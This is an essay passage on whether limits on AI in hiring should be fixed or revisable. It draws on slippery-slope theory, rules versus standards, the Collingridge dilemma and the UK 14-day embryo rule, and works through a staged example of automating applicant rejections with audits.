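People can support a fixed line without believing that AI should never cross it. Someone who objects only to the mistakes of today's hiring tools may still want the law to keep a limit for ten years, because they don't trust employers or politicians to judge when the tools are good enough. Much of the case for fixed lines rests on practical concerns like this one.

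### Lines that everyone can see

A fixed line is easy to enforce if anyone can tell when somebody has crossed it. For example, an inspector can check whether a manager signed a dismissal letter. It is harder to check whether AI influenced the manager too much, because the inspector would have to know what the manager was thinking.

An obvious line also helps people who would each keep to a limit if they expected others to. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These were focal points, choices that people make because they expect others to make them too. Schelling thought limits in war worked similarly. Two armies can recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, while "some gas" leaves open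 how much, where and against whom.

Suppose ten employers are each willing to have a person read every application, which takes 25 hours per vacancy, as long as their competitors do the same. The rule "a person reads every application" gives them a focal point, which a 30 percent minimum would not, because somebody would soon ask why it shouldn't be 25 percent.

A line that is easy to recognise can still be in a bad place. The rule "a person signs every rejection" is easy to recognise, but a recruiter can follow it by signing fifty at a time.

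### Slippery slopes

Fixed lines may also prevent a small concession from leading to a large one. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), defines a slippery slope as a case where accepting A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about B, which you oppose. Even if A and B are easy to tell apart, the risk depends on whether other voters, judges and legislators will draw the line between them.

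Volokh's main example is gun registration, which could make confiscation more likely by making it cheaper, since the government would no longer have to search every home. Several of the mechanisms apply to hiring, where A might be letting AI rank applicants and B letting it reject them with no human approval:

- **Cost.** An employer that already puts every application through a ranking tool can switch on automatic rejection for almost nothing.
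- **Attitudes.** People may infer from the legality of ranking that there is nothing wrong with software judging applicants.
- **Small changes.** A recruiter who reads 10 percent fewer applications each year goes from 100 to 35 in a decade, and no single year's cut seems worth a fight.
- **Political power.** If employers need fewer recruiters, fewer people have a professional reason to oppose automatic rejection.

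Cost is the most plausible of these mechanisms, since the recruiter with 480 unread applications has already moved most of the way toward letting AI decide. Changing attitudes look like a weaker explanation, because polls since 2022 don't show people getting used to AI in hiring.

A compromise can also fail because it is too hard to administer. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* gives the example of the US Supreme Court, which once came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity seemed so hard to apply. A law that allows AI advice but requires "meaningful" human review could fail for the same reason.

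Fear of a slippery slope can block a measure that people would otherwise accept, which Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency. For example, a union might oppose software that flags possible safety violations only because it expects automatic dismissals to follow. If the law firmly ruled out automatic dismissals, the union could agree to the software. So a fixed line in one place can allow more flexibility elsewhere.

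Volokh doesn't think a slippery slope argument is always reason enough to refuse a step, since nearly every useful step carries some risk of leading to a worse one. Refusing the first step can be risky too, if the alternative to a ranking tool is reviewing applications in order of arrival.

### What precise rules cost

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. According to Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, rules typically cost more to write, while standards cost more to follow and to apply, because people and courts have to work out what they mean in each case. As a rough formula, a rule is worth writing if:

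N × (s − r) > W

Here N is the number of times somebody has to work out what the law requires, s is the cost each time under a standard, r is the cost each time under a rule, and W is the extra cost of writing the rule. If a precise rule on hiring software costs $1.8 million more to write than a standard, and employers each spend $100 on legal advice instead of $600, the savings cover the extra cost after 3,600 employers have consulted the rule.

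Many more employers than that use hiring software, which favours a rule. But changes in technology can make a precise rule obsolete. If the rule lasts two years instead of ten, those 3,600 occasions have to occur within two years, after which the legislature has to pay to write a new one.

A simple rule also forbids some harmless uses and allows some harmful ones. "No AI may reject an applicant" would stop software from turning away people who lack a legally required licence. It would arguably allow the recruiter to ignore 480 people, because the software only ranked them. Kaplow points out that this problem comes from making a law simple, not from deciding its content in advance. A legislature could add an exception for licences and a clause about unread applications. But each addition makes the line harder to see, and the main argument for a fixed line was that people could see it easily.

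Employers can also relabel decisions as advice. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues looked for the bias audits that New York City requires of employers with automated hiring tools. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. This doesn't show that the other 373 broke the law, because some may not have used such tools, and the city lets employers judge whether a tool counts. An employer that decides its software merely assists recruiters won't publish an audit, and an outsider can't tell whether that decision is right.

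### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about timing. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so much a part of daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

A fixed line drawn early is likely to be in the wrong place, but waiting to draw it is likely to bring resistance from people who already depend on the technology. Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. For an employer, that could mean keeping a recruiter who can still screen applications by hand and not signing a five-year contract for untested software.

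The problem is worse when AI comes inside a product that people bought for another reason. Suppose a company buys software to keep track of applications. Along the way, the software:

1. merges applications that look like duplicates
2. turns each CV into a standard form
3. applies the answers to yes-or-no questions
4. filters by distance from the workplace
5. ranks the remaining applicants
6. summarises the best of them
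7. sorts applicants' emails, some into spam
8. drops people who don't book an interview within 48 hours

A mistake in merging duplicates can eliminate an applicant as surely as a low score, even though merging doesn't seem like a consequential decision. If each of the eight steps wrongly removes 5 percent of the good applicants who reach it, the process loses about a third of all good applicants (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34 percent). A regulator who examined each step separately might find them all acceptable.

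The same is true of errands. An agent with permission to order groceries also chooses the shop, the substitutes and the delivery slot, and perhaps whether to start a free trial that later costs $15 a month.

A rule about "AI decisions" requires somebody to decide which of these steps count. A more robust rule would cover the result, for example that no qualified applicant is eliminated unless a person has read the application. That rule applies to all eight steps and any the supplier adds later, though somebody still has to define "qualified".

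Even a well-drawn line needs a way to stop the software. Hill points out that a policy that can't interrupt the workflow provides little control. If the software sends rejections overnight and the compliance officer sees a report once a quarter, the officer can record violations but not prevent them.

### The 14-day rule for embryo research

Scientists who study human embryos have worked under a fixed line for decades. In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a ban on keeping a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, and Parliament made this law in 1990. At around 14 days an embryo usually develops the primitive streak, the first sign of a basic body plan. Warnock conceded that the number was partly arbitrary but thought it essential to have one, because "everyone can count up to 14", quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish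 the 14-day rule for human embryo research*.

For many years the rule prevented almost no research. According to the law firm Bristows' *Human embryo research*, growing embryos for longer than 14 days would have been "a purely imaginary notion" to the people who drafted it. Laboratories could grow embryos for only about seven days until 2016, when British and American teams reached 12 to 13. According to Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?*, the teams could have grown them for longer but had to destroy them because of the limit.

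Five years later, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines are influential worldwide, removed research on human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited activities (Servick, 2021, *Stem cell guidelines open door to more permissive research on human embryos*). The society kept that change when it revised the guidelines in 2025 (ISSCR, 2025).

Guidelines can't override national law, and British law hasn't changed. In 2024 the HFEA, Britain's fertility regulator, recommended a longer limit on human embryo research, 28 days according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. But the regulator can only advise, and the government and Parliament decide. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, has been reviewing the rule and planned to report in autumn 2026. On 3 December, its *Public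 dialogue* still described whether to revisit the rule as an open question.

The rule's history supports parts of both cases. The British limit has held for 36 years, including ten in which scientists had good reason to want it gone. The rule may also have made other changes easier. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos purely for research, which Dutch law had banned. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the law keeps the 14-day maximum and forbids implanting the embryos. The bill would have failed if two supporters had voted the other way, so those limits may have been decisive, as Volokh's argument would suggest, though nobody seems to have asked the senators whether they were. Opponents saw the vote as a step down a slope. *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific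 research* (Darroch, 2026) reports that one senator warned against opening the door to a "sliding scale".

The rule also has the usual faults of a simple limit. The Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that supports the extension, says the rule deters scientists from permitted projects that come close to 14 days. The rule also doesn't cover embryo models that scientists build from stem cells, which nobody had in mind in 1984. As these models improve, they may closely resemble real embryos or even become able to feel pain. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics proposes combining a few legal red lines for them, such as a ban on implanting them to start a pregnancy, with a "regulatory sandbox" where officials can test more flexible rules.

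Supporters of fixed lines might find the timing discouraging, because pressure to extend the limit on embryo research grew once it began to stop scientists from doing work they wanted to do. A limit that moves as soon as it becomes inconvenient achieves very little. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun and colleagues, quoted by Lancaster University, describe the rule as a policy tool that made room for research while showing respect for people who disagreed about it. They would reply that it was never meant to mark the moment when an embryo acquires moral status. On this view, the line was fixed but not absolute, and revising it now betrays no principle.

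The comparison with hiring fails in several ways. British embryo research is done in a small number of licensed laboratories, and Thompson says in *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo* that they must account for every embryo. Employers don't need a licence to screen applicants, and many don't know exactly what their software does. A limit in days is also easy to measure, but nobody has found an equally simple way to measure how much a recruiter relied on a score.

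The biggest difference is that the 14-day rule had 26 years to become established before anyone could break it, whereas thousands of employers are already using AI screening by the time a legislature votes on it. Better hiring tools would also resolve many of the objections to automated screening, but better laboratory techniques don't settle what people owe to an embryo. The rule is therefore good evidence that a clear limit can hold despite temptation where records are good and the regulator is strong, but much weaker evidence that a similar limit would work for hiring.

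### How to revise a line on purpose

The EU's AI Act makes some lines easier to move than others. The European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list within areas the Act already covers, such as employment, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It can remove a use only if that use no longer poses a significant risk and the removal doesn't lower the overall level of protection. The Commission must consider every year whether the list and the bans need changing, but it can't change the bans itself. Lifting the ban on emotion recognition at work, for example, would take a new law.

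Regulators of driverless cars grant permission in stages. In California, a company needs one permit to test cars with a safety driver, another to test them without one and a third to offer them to the public. The state can also withdraw permission. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after one of the company's cars hit a pedestrian, whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. The state said, among other things, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. This approach works less well when failures are harder to see than a crash, as in hiring, where a wrongful rejection looks just like a correct one.

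Before the first stage, an employer can test the AI without acting on its decisions. The software records what it would have decided, people make the real decisions without seeing its answers, and someone compares the two. This exposes applicants to no extra risk. But in hiring, a disagreement between the two doesn't show which decision was right, so the employer also needs to interview some of the people the tool would have rejected.

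Software can change after it has passed its tests. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* reports that a British commission has recommended that medical AI have "predetermined change control plans", which American regulators already use. Such a plan describes in advance which changes the product may undergo and sets limits on them. A hiring tool could have a similar plan, under which the supplier might be free to add new file formats but have to repeat the tests before changing how the tool scores people.

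An expiry date forces somebody to reconsider a permission, but they may not think hard about it. In 2001 the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an end date of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it renewed the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020. Legislators find it hard to withdraw a power that an agency uses every day, and managers will have the same difficulty with software their staff rely on daily.

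The default therefore matters. Under most current software settings, the AI keeps making decisions until somebody intervenes. If its permission to reject applicants instead expired after a year, the decision would return to a person unless somebody renewed the permission.

Finally, some protections, such as the right to appeal, can stay fixed while the level of automation changes. If rejected applicants can always ask a person to review their case, a mistaken decision to let AI decide more does less damage, and the appeals give early warning of the problem.

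### One employer moves from L2 to L4

Suppose a logistics company advertises for a forklift driver every month and gets 500 applications each time. The job requires a forklift licence and night work, and about 300 applicants don't qualify. The company is at L2 because its AI flags applications that seem to fall short and a recruiter reads all 500, which takes 25 hours. The company wants the AI to reject the unqualified applicants itself.

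It does not plan to let the AI reject people for low scores. With a validity of 0.4, about eight of the 200 lowest-scoring applicants, or 4 percent, would be among the 50 who would do the job best. That error rate is well above the 1.5 percent threshold calculated with applicants' losses included. Whether someone has a licence is much easier to determine, and there is a correct answer.

| Step | What the AI does | Evidence needed first | Who approves | What reverses it |
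|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, with a trial on paper | Records whom it would reject; the recruiter decides before seeing its answer | A test on past applications | Head of recruitment | Signs that the recruiter has stopped deciding independently |
| L3 | Prepares rejections; the recruiter approves each one | Over three vacancies, it wrongly flags no more qualified people than the recruiter rejects | Head of recruitment and a lawyer | The recruiter finds more errors than in the trial |
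| L4 | Sends rejections; the recruiter can reverse them | 200 random rejections, thoroughly checked, with no mistakes | A panel that includes a staff representative and excludes the supplier and whoever's budget benefits | Two mistakes in a monthly sample of 50, a significant software change, a different job, or 12 months without renewal |

Two hundred checks without a mistake satisfy Lijo's rule for a 1.5 percent threshold, but a tool that is wrong once in 200 cases on average would fail this test more often than not. A single mistake therefore needn't end the attempt, though the company would then need about 315 checks in total to be equally confident.

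The same checks provide little evidence about smaller groups. If only 20 of the 200 applicants are over 55 and the company finds no mistakes among them, the error rate for that age group could still be as high as about 14 percent. A tool might fail to recognise an old form of licence that mostly older drivers hold. The company should therefore check extra applications from groups that are rare in the sample.

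The monthly sample is meant to detect a rise in the error rate. If the rate rises to 5 percent, the chance of finding at least two mistakes among 50 rejections is 72 percent in the first month and 92 percent within two months. If it stays at 0.5 percent, false alarms occur in fewer than 3 percent of months, and their only consequence is a return to manual approval while someone investigates.

At L4 the recruiter still reads the 200 applications from people who qualify, which takes ten hours. Checking 50 rejections at six minutes each takes another five hours. The company saves ten of its original 25 hours, which is probably less than the supplier promised. But the recruiter reads every qualified person's application unless the tool makes a mistake.

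Throughout, each rejected applicant is told which requirement the AI thought they lacked and can reply with evidence, such as a photograph of their licence. A human answers each reply before the company picks its interviewees. If six of the 300 send a valid licence that was in their original application, the error rate is at least 2 percent, and the company should go back to L3 without waiting for the next sample. In the EU, the company would also need one of Article 22's exceptions before moving to L4.

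### Would a revisable line only ever loosen?

Critics of revisable lines expect them to loosen in practice. Employers and suppliers gain from each relaxation, so they will bring evidence to every review. Rejected applicants won't, because most don't know they have lost anything. In the embryo debate, the leading proposals would double the limit. The bioethicist Sarah Chan, quoted by BioEdge, argues that people should be equally free to say they want it stricter.

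Revision can also make the line stricter. The ISSCR's 2025 update expanded oversight of embryo models and banned using them for ectogenesis, the growth of a fetus outside the body, according to BioNews' *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models, bans ectogenesis*. Colorado's rules on material influence became stricter in November 2026. A good design can also make tightening easier than loosening. In the logistics company, any panel member could be allowed to return the tool to L3, while moving it to L4 would need a majority. Volokh suggests combining changes so that both sides gain something, which might mean allowing automatic rejection only with a faster appeal.

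Critics of fixed lines reply that people ignore them, as recruiters do when they approve rejections in bulk. An employer that breaks a rule also has a reason not to record what its software does, so nobody learns whether the line was in the right place. But scientists haven't ignored the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab, which suggests that people ignore lines more because they are weakly enforced than because they are fixed.

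Revisable lines need enforcement as much as fixed ones do. The logistics company would have to spend months on trials and checks to get permission for automatic rejection, which its software can already do. If it could switch automatic rejection on without anyone noticing, it would have little reason to collect the evidence.
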